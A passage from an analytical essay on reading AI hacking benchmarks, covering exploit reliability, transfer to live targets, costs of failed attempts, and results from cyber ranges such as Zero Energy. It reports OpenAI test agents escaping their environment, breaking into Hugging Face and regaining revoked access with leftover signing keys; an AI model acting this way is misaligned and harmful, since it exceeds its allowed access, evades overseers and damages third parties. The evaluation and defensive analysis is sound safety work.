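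Attackers can rehearse least against hosted services. An online payroll service, for example, runs on its provider's machines, so attackers can't download a copy to practise on. They can study any open-source components they know it uses, and they can open their own account and experiment there without locking the victim's account. But each try reaches the provider, which can watch for abuse, close the account or change the service overnight. Apart from studying the open-source parts, attackers must do nearly all their searching on the live service. A high score on downloadable programs is therefore poor evidence about an attack on such a service, even if the flaw would be easy to exploit.

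### Use pass@k for the offline steps only

Pass@k describes the steps in the offline column and shouldn't be applied to the whole chain. Lee and Brumley similarly warn against reading their own benchmark's scores as a rate of successful attacks, because the benchmark doesn't test whether an exploit would still work if the program's version or memory state were different, or whether the attacker could keep access afterwards.

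The distinction also helps in interpreting AI companies' ratings of their models. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out complete, novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A model could meet the first condition entirely through offline work, while the second covers the whole attack. GPT-6 Astra is rated Critical, and the cybersecurity results in OpenAI's launch announcement, including benchmark scores and exploits for browsers and operating systems, all concern offline work.

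Offline work can still improve the attacker's chances in the live steps. Cheng and colleagues point out that someone using an exploit on a real target may get only one attempt, so buyers of exploits care a great deal about reliability. They describe a V8 flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using an approach that two human experts had discussed and dismissed as too complex. After finding a first exploit, an attacker can use extra offline runs to look for a more reliable one.

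To see how far the wrong measure can mislead, suppose an agent produces a working exploit in 10% of its runs. With a working exploit, it completes all the live steps 30% of the time, and failing any of them ends the attack. Suppose also that an evaluator tests the whole chain on a simulated network, such as the company network in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), and resets everything between runs. The evaluator would record a pass@1 of 3% and a pass@50 of 78%.

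With 50 offline runs, the attacker has a 99.5% chance of obtaining a working exploit but gets only one attempt on the live network, which makes the overall chance of success about 30%. The pass@1 is too low by a factor of ten because it counts offline failures as failed attacks, even though the attacker can retry offline at almost no cost. The pass@50 is too high because it assumes 50 attempts on the live network. Another 50 offline runs would raise the overall chance by less than a fifth of a percentage point, unless the attacker used them to make the exploit more reliable.

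## Check whether an exploit that works on the copy works on the target

The transfer rate is the chance that an exploit that works on the attacker's offline copy also works on its first use against the live target. It can be well below 1. Most benchmark scores leave it out because the agent practises and is graded on the same software version with the same settings.

### Why an exploit fails on the target

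The target may run a different version of the software, or the same version with different settings. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that enabling a service, adding a browser extension or changing one setting can create or remove a way in.

*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) shows that an exploit built for one version of a system often needs changes to work on another. In the study, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol turned publicly known flaws in the Linux kernel into exploits for Android phones. It developed them on virtual phones, and 17 passed an independent check. The agent then adapted each exploit to two other builds of the kernel. All 34 adaptations worked, at costs from $1.61 to $838, but the study describes only three that needed no change to the exploit's code. Many of the others relied on details that differ between builds, such as the positions of data in memory. An attacker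 who guessed the build wrongly and used the original exploit would probably have failed.

Even if the copy's version and settings exactly match the target's, the state of the target's memory is still unknown. Many exploits work only if certain pieces of data are next to each other in memory. The layout depends on everything the machine has done since it started, and other users' programs keep changing it while the exploit runs. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured this background activity in *Playing for K(H)eaps*, a study of how reliably Linux kernel exploits work. In one pool of kernel memory, an idle test machine performed about one operation a second on each processor, while a busy one performed nearly 58,000 a second.

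The copy may also lack the target's defences. The V8 exploit that GPT-5.4 wrote in 71 minutes ran against a program with several protections turned off. When Wang and colleagues turned them on, the model could no longer break in. Their wider test with standard defences was easier than a real transfer because each model could write a new exploit for the defended program. An attacker who discovers the defences only on the live target has to rely on the old exploit getting past them. The test also did not include commercial security software, which could block still more exploits.

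A copy can also make an attack easier than it would be on the target. Its owner has administrator access and can pause the program or inspect its memory. In most of the *Aftershock* runs that used up their budget, the agent had built parts of an attack but could not make them work without such aids. One program took full control of the virtual phone when the agent launched it from a developer's command line, but it failed as an ordinary app because repackaging it had changed the layout of memory.

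An attacker can't easily tell why an exploit failed on the live target. It may have been built for the wrong version, a security product may have blocked it, or it may have failed by chance. Retrying the same exploit makes sense only if it failed by chance. On a copy, the attacker can read the logs to find out the cause.

An attacker sometimes can't tell whether an exploit worked. In *Ulysses*, Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on deliberately flawed web pages and compared the agents' own judgement with an independent check. Only 42% of the successes claimed by their full system were real, and 19% of those claimed by a simpler agent. This is less of a problem when an exploit gives the attacker a working connection to the machine, because the connection shows that the exploit worked.

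### How reliable exploits are when people measure them

Zeng and colleagues collected public exploits for 17 flaws in the Linux kernel. They made a baseline version of each exploit with no measures to improve reliability, and an improved version with up to four. They ran each version 5,000 times on an idle virtual machine and 5,000 times on one busy with a web server's workload. They counted a run as finished when the exploit succeeded or crashed the kernel.

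The baseline exploits succeeded 38.6% of the time and the improved ones 90.9%. Averaging the study's results for each exploit separately by workload shows how much the other activity on the machine matters:

| Exploits | Idle machine | Busy machine | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 17 flaws | 51.7% | 25.5% | 38.6% |
| Improved, 17 flaws | 96.8% | 85.1% | 90.9% |
| As published by their authors, 12 flaws | 79.7% | 54.3% | 67.0% |
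| Improved, the same 12 flaws | 97.7% | 84.7% | 91.2% |

The paper overstates the improvement over the published exploits. It compares 54.30% for the published versions with 91.15% for the improved ones, but the first figure covers only busy machines, while the second also includes machines that weren't busy. Across both kinds of machine, the figures are 67% for the published versions and 91% for the improved ones.

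Success rates for some individual exploits varied far more than the averages. One published exploit worked 99.3% of the time on the idle machine and 0.5% of the time on the busy one. An attacker who had tested it on an idle copy would have expected it to work almost every time, but it would almost always have failed on a busy server.

Experts can misjudge how a technique affects an exploit. Seven of the 11 experts Zeng and colleagues interviewed believed that one common technique improved exploits for all three types of flaw in the study, but when measured, it lowered one exploit's success rate from 97.6% to 0.1%.

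The exact rates are specific to flaws from 2010 to 2018, all of which the researchers put into one version of the kernel. Zeng and colleagues also caution that real systems mix quiet and busy periods. I would use the study to estimate the gap between a quiet copy and a busy target, but not to predict how reliable a kernel exploit written today would be.

For AI-written exploits, *Aftershock* provides newer figures. Shehada and Qian ran each of the 17 exploits ten times, each time on a freshly started virtual phone:

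| Successes in ten trials | Number of exploits |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |

The median success rate was 90%, and the average was 84%. With only ten trials, an exploit that worked every time might still have a true success rate as low as 72%. A freshly started virtual phone is also presumably less busy than a phone in everyday use.

The researchers then tried nine of the exploits on real Pixel phones, in 14 combinations of exploit, phone and Android version, and 12 worked. The agent could develop and test on the phone before the final check, so the result shows what an attacker can do after buying the same model of phone as the victim and installing the same software. It doesn't measure how often an exploit that works on a copy also works on the target.

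Two of the nine exploits show that results on a copy can be a poor guide to results on real phones. One worked in all ten virtual trials but failed on a Pixel 9 under both Android versions because the phone's timing was different, and the agent couldn't fix the problem. Another worked in only one of ten virtual trials but passed on both the Pixel 9 and the Pixel 10 after it was adapted. The study doesn't report how often it would work on those phones if run again.

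### What an attacker gains by testing for reliability

Offline runs can also make an existing exploit more reliable, which can raise the transfer rate. In *Aftershock*, five of the 17 exploits had success rates below 80% when first tested, and the researchers asked the agent to improve them without telling it how. One went from four successes in ten to ten in ten for $7.76, while another was still at 30% after $305. The results differed mainly because of the flaws being exploited. Exploits became reliable if they didn't depend on split-second timing, or if they could miss and try again without crashing the phone.

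On a single live phone identical to the copy, the $7.76 exploit's chance of working on first use would have risen from roughly 40% to above 72%. A benchmark that stopped at the first success would have recorded the same score before and after this improvement.

Many benchmarks stop there. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 45 tasks, each requiring one building block of a kernel exploit. An agent could submit several attempts in a run and needed only one to pass, even if later ones failed. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an agent can build the required piece at all, but as with ExploitBench's unlimited submissions, an unreliable exploit can pass if the agent submits it often enough.

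Running the agent again doesn't show how reliably a finished exploit works either. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an input that triggers each flaw and repeated the whole test five times from clean machines. On Linux, it solved 40.8% of the 25 tasks in an average repeat and 21 of them at least once. On Windows, it solved 24% of the 20 tasks in an average repeat and 7 of them at least once. These figures measure how consistently the agent produces a passing result. To test the exploit itself, an evaluator has to save it and run it again.

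An attacker can test a finished exploit many times, because each run takes computer time but no further work from the model. If it succeeds 59 times in a row on fresh copies, the attacker can be 95% confident that it works at least 95% of the time on machines like those. They can repeat the test on a busy copy, on one with security software installed, or on each version that the target might be running. A first-success score therefore overstates the chance of success on the target for an attacker who uses the first exploit that works, and understates it for one who keeps testing.

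### Why trying the same exploit again may not help

Reliability testing can't correct a wrong guess about what the target is. Suppose the attacker's copy has a 60% chance of matching the target. If it matches, each try of the exploit has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others. If it doesn't match, no try will work. The transfer rate is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%.

Someone who treated the tries as independent would expect three of them to succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.46^3, which is about 90%. The correct figure is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1^3), or about 60%:

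| Tries with the same exploit | If failures were independent | If a mismatch makes every try fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 79% | 59.4% |
| 3 | 90% | 59.9% |
| Any number | Approaches 100% | Never above 60% |

The failures are correlated, since one hidden fact about the target can cause all of them. The first failure is therefore evidence of a mismatch. Before the first try, the attacker thought there was a 60% chance that the copy matched the target. That try had a 46% chance of failing, including a 6% chance that the copy matched but the exploit failed by bad luck. After the failure, the probability of a match falls to 13% (6/46), and the next try has a 12% chance of working.

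These calculations assume that the target allows further tries, but a failed exploit may crash the machine or alert its owner. Even with unlimited tries, the ceiling stays at 60%.

The attacker could do better by preparing a different exploit offline. Suppose they know the target has a 60% chance of running one version and a 40% chance of running another, and they have an exploit for each that works 90% of the time on its own version and never on the other. If they try the first exploit and then, if it fails, the second, they have a 90% chance of success within two tries, compared with 59% if they use the first exploit both times. If they find out the version beforehand, they have a 90% chance in one try, though the defenders may be able to see them looking for it.

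More runs on the same copy can raise the 0.9 part of the transfer rate, but raising the 0.6 part requires better information about the target or a wider range of copies.

### What to ask of a benchmark

Three questions show how much a score reveals about the transfer rate. Did the evaluators run the finished exploit again? Did they run it on a fresh machine? Had the agent already worked with that machine's configuration? Four tests that check exploits by running them give these answers:

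| Test | Finished exploit run again? | On a fresh machine? | On a configuration new to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | No, one pass is enough | Linux payloads each run on a clean virtual machine | No |
| Lee and Brumley (ExploitBench) | Three rounds, all of which must succeed | No, only the program restarts, with its memory rearranged | No |
| Oke and colleagues | Yes, after the agent has finished | Not stated | No |
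| Shehada and Qian | Ten times | Yes | No; the agent could adapt the exploit to each new build and phone first |

None of the four examines whether an exploit works the first time it is run on a configuration the agent has not seen. An evaluator could test this by holding back several versions and settings of the target, letting the agent finish its exploit on one copy, and then running that exploit once on each held-back configuration without letting the agent revise it. The share of runs that succeeded would directly estimate the transfer rate if the range of configurations resembled what an attacker would meet.

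Until evaluators publish such figures, a reader can multiply the measured reliability by their own estimate of the chance that the copy matches the target. The *Aftershock* exploits averaged 84% reliability, so an attacker who is certain of the phone's model and software might expect about an 84% chance of success on first use. An attacker with only a 50% chance of having guessed both correctly should expect about 42%. Both figures are probably too high if the victim's phone is busier than the virtual ones.

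## List what a failed attempt on a live system costs

A failed attempt on a live target can end an attacker's whole operation or have no consequences. It can set the attacker back in four ways: the defenders notice the attacker, something crashes, an account locks, or the defenders close the way in. One often leads to another, as when an engineer investigating a crash finds the flaw and patches it.

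| Loss | What the defender sees | What the attacker loses | For how long | Confined to one target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An alert or a log entry | Nothing until someone acts on it, then anything from one connection to the whole operation | Minutes if the defender only blocks an address, for good if they remove the attacker | Usually, unless the victim shares what it found |
| Crash | A program or machine stops or restarts | Any access that depended on the crashed program | Seconds if it restarts by itself | Usually, unless someone studies the crash |
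| Account lockout | A count of failed logins, or a complaint from the account's owner | Further guesses at that account | From a minute to whenever the owner resets the account | Yes |
| Lost access | The flaw, the stolen password or the exploit itself | The way in | For good, on systems where the defender has fixed the problem | A changed password, yes; a patch or an exposed exploit, no |

### Detection: an alert is not a response

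An alert is a message from security software that something looks suspicious. A response takes something away from the attacker, for example by blocking an address, disabling an account or disconnecting a machine. Software can do both within a second. If a person has to read the alert and decide what to do, the attacker can keep working in the meantime, and if nobody reads it, the attacker loses nothing.

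A blocked request is hardly a bigger setback. If a firewall rejects one request and does nothing else, the attacker loses one try and can send a different request a moment later.

The best-known figures on how long defenders take to notice intruders come from Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins for its clients. According to its *M-Trends 2026*, the median intrusion it investigated in 2025 had lasted 14 days before anyone detected it, up from 11 the year before. The long-term trend is still downward, since Fixed Intel, a site that summarises security news, gives a median of 146 days for 2015. Fixed Intel also reports that victims detected 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves and learned of 34% from an outsider. The median was nine days when the victim found the intruder and 25 when an outsider did.

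In half of these cases, then, the intruder went undetected for the first two weeks, despite any mistakes. But the figures don't show how long a failed try goes unnoticed. They measure the time from entry to detection, so they leave out attacks that never got in and intrusions that nobody has found yet. They also don't cover the time between detection and the intruder's removal, which may be long.

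The median covers very different attackers. Mandiant describes criminals who aim for immediate damage, and spies who stay hidden for long periods by using unmonitored edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls that connect a company's network to the internet. Many of these devices can't run the security software used on the company's other computers. A failed try may leave only a line in a log that nobody collects, and if the device crashes and restarts, the staff may blame the power supply. An attacker can retry on such a device almost as freely as on a copy, as long as it restarts after each crash. If it stays down, the office loses its internet connection and somebody will investigate.

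### Crashes: BlueKeep and Triton

BlueKeep is a flaw in the remote desktop service of older versions of Windows. Microsoft patched it in May 2019, and that autumn attackers used it to install cryptocurrency-mining software on unpatched machines. Their exploit was unreliable and sometimes crashed the machine instead. Some of those machines were honeypots, decoys that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont had set up around the world to attract attacks. Beaumont reported on 2 November that nearly all of them had crashed. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, then found the exploit in the memory that one of them had saved as it crashed.

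The crashes had started well before anyone recognised them. *Microsoft works with researchers to detect and protect against new RDP exploits*, a Microsoft post from that November, dates the first honeypot crashes to 23 October, ten days before Beaumont's report. In Microsoft's data, crashes of the remote desktop service rose from about 10 to 100 a day starting on 6 September, when a public version of the exploit came out.

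The exploit failed because of the kind of mismatch that lowers the transfer rate. Sean Dillon, one of its developers, traced the honeypot crashes to the exploit's failure to account for a Windows patch for Meltdown, an unrelated flaw.

The crashes revealed the attacks. Researchers obtained the attackers' software, and Microsoft linked it to an earlier mining campaign that had used the same control server. But most of the potential victims stayed vulnerable. Jan Kopriva of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks across the internet, checked that November whether the news had made people patch faster, and found that the number of vulnerable machines was still falling at about the same rate.

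The attackers who used the Triton malware lost far more. In 2017, they broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety controllers, the computers that shut the plant down if it becomes dangerous. They installed Triton, which could reprogram the controllers. *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"* (2017), by Johnson, Caban and colleagues at FireEye, the security company that investigated, describes the attack. The code on some controllers' redundant processors no longer matched, so those controllers shut the plant down safely. The owner then began the investigation that uncovered the malware. FireEye thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while they were still working out how to do physical damage.

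That shutdown, in August, was the second. The attackers had already tripped the controllers in June. Martin Giles (2019) reports in *Triton is the world's most murderous malware, and it's spreading* that people at the plant blamed the June shutdown on a mechanical fault. The first failure stopped an entire plant but had no consequences for the attackers, because nobody recognised it as an attack. After the second, they lost a target whose company network they had been inside since 2014.

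The attackers also lost the malware's secrecy everywhere, because FireEye published a description of it. Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, worked on a fix for the flaw the malware had used. But in 2019 FireEye found the group inside a second industrial site, and according to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, members of the conspiracy later tried to hack an American company that ran similar plants.

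### When a crash costs almost nothing

Many internet services restart after a crash to stay available, which can help an attacker. In *Hacking Blind*, Bittau, Belay and colleagues (2014) broke into servers without a copy of the program, learning only whether each request crashed it. Their automated tool needed fewer than 4,000 requests, or about 20 minutes, to exploit a flaw in the web server nginx. The server restarted right after each crash with the same memory layout, so they could run a search on the live machine that would normally need an offline copy. They recommend rearranging the program's memory at every restart, which makes what the attacker learned from earlier crashes useless.

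The number of tries needed is known for regreSSHion, a flaw in OpenSSH, the software administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The security company Qualys (2024) describes the flaw in *regreSSHion: RCE in OpenSSH's server, on glibc-based Linux systems*. A try succeeds only if its timing is almost perfect, and a failed one ends only the process handling that connection.

On a 32-bit test machine, Qualys needed about 10,000 tries on average to get the timing right. The server allowed 100 unfinished logins at once and dropped each after two minutes, so this took three to four hours. The exploit also had to guess a memory address and was right only half the time, so gaining full control of the server took about 20,000 tries on average, or six to eight hours. Qualys had not finished an exploit for 64-bit machines, where the address is harder to guess.

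A single try therefore had about a 0.005% chance of working, yet an attacker could expect to take over an unwatched 32-bit server overnight. Ordinary defences would have changed that a great deal. The calculations below start from Qualys's averages and assume that the tries are independent:

| Defence | Tries the attacker gets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard limits | 3,000 an hour | Success in 6.7 hours on average |
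| Allow 10 unfinished logins at once instead of 100 | 300 an hour | Success in 67 hours on average |
| Block an address for 10 minutes after 5 unfinished logins | 25 an hour from each address | 33 days on average from one address, 8 hours from 100 |
| Block an address for good after 5 unfinished logins | 5 from each address | About 4,000 addresses needed on average |
| A person shuts the attacker out after one hour | 3,000 in all | 14% chance of success |
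| Accept connections only from the company's own network | None from outside | An outsider must first get into that network |

Lowering the limit on unfinished logins slows the attack without reducing the number of tries it takes. It also lets the attacker more easily fill every slot and lock out the administrators, who would probably notice. Blocking addresses works well against an attacker with one computer but poorly against one who controls thousands.

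An average attack could also produce about 20,000 log lines recording a timeout before login, and Qualys says a large number of these lines is a sign of the attack. The lines help only if software or a person reads them and responds. A tool that blocks addresses after several wrong passwords might not stop the attack, because the attacker never enters a password. OpenSSH's developers fixed the flaw in version 9.8, which also makes the server temporarily refuse addresses that crash it or repeatedly fail to complete a login.

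### Account lockouts

A lockout is the most predictable of the four losses because the site sets the number of failures in advance. NIST's limit of 100 consecutive failures is a maximum, and many systems set a lower one. Entra, Microsoft's login service for companies, by default locks an account for one minute after ten failures and for longer if they continue. These delays make a million guesses impractical, but may add only a few minutes to an attack that needs 20.

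The defender sees the failed logins and may also hear from the account's owner, who is now locked out. The attacker loses only that account and can still skip the passwords they have already tried.

Attackers who know the limit can stay below it by making a few guesses at each of several accounts. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard: Guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) describes how a Russian state group guessed the password of one of the company's old test accounts this way. The group had to keep the number of attempts low to avoid detection and lockouts. The attack began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024. An AI agent guessing as fast as it could would not have gained that access, even with the same list of passwords.

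### Lost access

The attacker loses a way in when the defender changes a stolen password, patches the flaw or obtains the exploit. A new password protects one account, or several if the owner had reused the old one. A patch protects everyone who installs it. An exposed exploit can lead to a patch for every user of the product, and security companies can update their software to detect it.

The rarer an exploit is, the more an attacker loses by exposing it. The BlueKeep attackers used a public exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, so they had little to lose by crashing machines. If nobody else knows about the flaw, the attacker risks losing every future use of the exploit each time they try it on a live system. For them, an exploit that fails half the time is much worse than one that nearly always works, even if the first target allows many retries.

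The loss also depends on how soon the attacker can find another flaw of the same quality. A human team may need months, but AI agents can sometimes do it in days, as OpenAI observed on its own network in July 2026.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face responded in July 2026

That month, OpenAI models taking the ExploitGym hacking test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them solve the test. They had already attacked OpenAI's own research network, so there were two sets of defenders. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

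| Date | Defender | Signal | Response | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | Alert about a scan of the research network | Staff investigated and let the test continue | None |
| 4–5 July | OpenAI | A software-download service failed, and an alert followed | Staff took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials | Lost that access, but had a new route to the internet by 8 July |
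| 9–13 July | Hugging Face | Blocked requests and signals from several security tools | None until the team cut off network access | Free to continue until 13 July |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI | Alert about unusual requests to its systems | Staff stopped the tests and removed accounts that the agents had created | Lost access |

On 27 June, people investigated the alert and correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test, so they advised that there was no need to stop the activity. An outsider scanning the network would not have had a known test to explain the activity, but any company that tests its own defences could make the same mistake and let a real intruder continue.

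The agents had gained administrator access to the download service, Artifactory, on 26 June. They kept that access until late on 4 July, when their heavy use made the service fail. As at the Saudi plant, an earlier warning had not led to a response, but the breakdown did. An investigation the next day found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover, and OpenAI took the service offline. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

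The response included a patch to the service and new restrictions, but it didn't hold the agents back for long. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had replaced the exploit that the defenders exposed and were reaching the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same product.

Revoking a credential may not keep an attacker out if they have also stolen the means to make new ones. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the system, and used them to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI's final response, over the following days, was to shut down the family of models involved and remove Artifactory from that research environment.

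At Hugging Face, the investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them failed. Some of those failures were not visible to Hugging Face, because the total includes actions on an outside server that the agents used as a base.

Earlier failures do not seem to have stopped the agents. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* notes that Hugging Face's defences blocked many requests over several days, but nobody reacted and the agent kept trying until it succeeded. The company's timeline describes an agent that changed channels when blocked and went back to earlier leads. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol got into a production machine, but its requests for wider access were refused. Other agents got that access by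 other routes.

Accounts differ on why the alerts didn't lead to a faster response. Kaspersky says that the software meant to connect separate signals detected the attack but failed to get people's attention. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) says that nobody connected the signals during the attack and that the alerts never received a high enough priority. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, writes for the security training organisation SANS that the early probes were each too minor to trigger an escalation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its AI-assisted detection system with connecting the signals and revealing the intrusion. The system probably connected the signals but didn't alert anyone urgently enough.

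The timing made this worse, because about two thirds of the recorded actions, by noze's daily counts, took place on Saturday and Sunday, 11 and 12 July. The agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so an alert left unread until Monday would be little better than no alert. The last recorded action came on Monday at 14:14 UTC, after the security team had cut off network access.

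Once Hugging Face responded, it replaced the stolen credentials and, according to Lee, rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. When OpenAI found some of those credentials in the agents' files on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face has also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The agents avoided some damaging failures. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Forlini that whenever an agent tried a destructive command on the cloud systems, it used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out. This let the agents test these commands on the live system without breaking anything, but the requests still reached that system, where a defender could have logged them.

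Hugging Face's investigators found that the thousands of failures hid the path that worked, so a failed try does not necessarily make discovery more likely. If people have to read the alerts one by one, an attacker who sets off a thousand may be harder to follow than one who sets off ten.

Defenders can reverse this by having software count the failures. Kaspersky advises automatically raising the priority when the number of blocked events jumps, and temporarily blocking or slowing the user or system causing them. It gives the example of hundreds of failed logins within ten minutes across four systems, which legitimate work rarely produces. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and decoy systems, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones and an attempt to use one is a clear sign of an intruder. Under a rule like Kaspersky's, an agent that needs 500 noisy tries would probably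 lose its access long before it succeeded, while one that needs five might never trigger the rule.

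## Check whether the test made failure costly

Few tests of AI agents contain anything like Kaspersky's rule. In most of them, an agent can fail 500 times and keep its access, its progress and its full marks. To find out whether a test made failure costly, ask five questions about it:

1. Where did the agent start? If it started inside the network, the score is the chance of success for an attacker who has already broken in.
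2. What did the evaluators reset, and when? A reset wipes out the consequences of earlier failures, so the network is as unprepared in run ten as it was in run one.
3. Did anything monitor the agent? If not, nothing could raise an alert, and only the agent's own transcript shows how noisy it was.
4. Did a person or a program respond during the run? Monitoring alone takes nothing from an attacker. When a US government team attacked two organisations at once, staff at one took the affected machines offline within 20 minutes and nobody at the other reacted, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026).
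5. Did the score fall when the agent set off an alert? Evaluators can charge for noise afterwards, even if nobody responded at the time.

A test with no defenders responding and no penalty for failed attempts measures what an attacker can do when nobody reacts. The score is still useful because many real networks are like that for a night or a weekend, but it can't predict what would happen on a network with an alert security team.

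Evaluators usually test whole attacks on a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises. Many ranges are undefended, meaning that no people or software respond to the attacker during the test.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built it and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

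The agent started with access to the network. The range had no active defenders and lacked the defensive software that companies often run, and the test did not penalize the agent for actions that would have set off alerts. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

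Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average over ten runs, or roughly 220 steps in total. Three runs completed all 32 steps, which accounts for 96 of that total, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps each. On a real network, the average failed run would have stalled more than halfway through the attack and left traces of about 18 steps for defenders to find.

A later version of the model finished the range in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Mythos's improvement from three to six between versions may be real, but ten runs are too few to show it. If the two versions were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time.

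If the evaluators pooled three runs, the earlier version would score 71% and the later one 97%, but no real attacker can restore the victim's network after each failure.

The starting point can also make a model look weaker than it is. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to get through to reach the industrial equipment, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with that equipment. The later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

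### Zero Energy

In April, the AI Security Institute said it would next build ranges with active monitoring, security software on each machine and real-time response. The Zero Energy range, whose results the institute published on 1 December 2026, has the security software but nobody to respond.

The Zero Energy range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separately administered groups of Windows machines, for the corporate, management and research parts of the business. Unlike earlier ranges, it contains no weak route for the agent to find, and experts reviewed its design to make it hard to attack. The agents started on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems, and their goal was to gain administrative control of the research machines.

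| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |

An unrelated fault in the test equipment cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Even if that run counts as a failure, the model succeeded 92% of the time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the widely reported figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, not a typical one. It also mentions the institute's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

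*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several of the test's limits, which the institute's technical report covers at length. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. One set of Windows defences, including a feature that protects stored credentials, was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

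The missing users could help or hurt an attacker. Users make mistakes an attacker can exploit, and their everyday activity makes an intruder harder to notice. An odd request should stand out on a range without users, but nobody at Zero Energy was watching for one.

A mistake in the router's settings also gave the agents more access than the institute intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside. The institute says this effectively put them in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. For the next version, it plans to start some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside it, so that it can measure breaking in separately. The 12 successes are evidence about what happens after an attacker gets in, but they don't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra would get in.

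Coverage of the test calls the range "hardened", meaning difficult to break into, which is easy to confuse with "defended", meaning that it actively responds to attacks. Hardening is also a matter of degree. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but it got through Zero Energy in every completed run. Both findings can be true, because Irregular used different targets and Zero Energy lacked some protections that a careful company would have.

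### When a single run is nearly always enough

GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@1 and pass@12 at Zero Energy are both 100%, so its success didn't depend on the evaluators resetting the network between runs. An attacker using it would very probably have succeeded with only one chance. Resets did matter at The Last Ones, where an attacker with one chance and the first version of Mythos would have failed seven times in ten.

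Unpenalized attempts within a run may still inflate the score, since the median run used 73.1 million tokens and the evaluators didn't count the failed attempts in it.

The institute found it most striking that both Astra models treated the range as a research problem. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier ranges. This behaviour makes it more important that tries carried no penalty, because on a live network a defender might notice each experiment.

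A real attacker could probably run some of those experiments on their own copies of the target's products, which they could often set up with an internet connection and some money. The agents couldn't do this because the range had no internet access. Zero Energy was easier than a real attack because nobody responded, but it may also have led the agents to do detectable things that a real attacker would avoid.

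The effect of a response would have depended on its speed. A 15.4-hour run that starts at 6 p.m. ends just before 9:30 the next morning. GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours would fit between Friday evening and Sunday lunchtime. If a company leaves its alerts unread over the weekend, as happened at Hugging Face, either model might finish before anyone looked. But if staff disconnect a machine within 20 minutes of an alert, an agent that triggers one in its first hour loses that machine less than a tenth of the way through a median run.

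Every completed run succeeded, so failed runs add nothing to the cost per success, and $168 is a fair guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra would spend on a network like this one. The figure is less useful if the first noisy mistake gets the attacker thrown out, because the money is then spent on a failed break-in and spending another $168 doesn't restore the lost access.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

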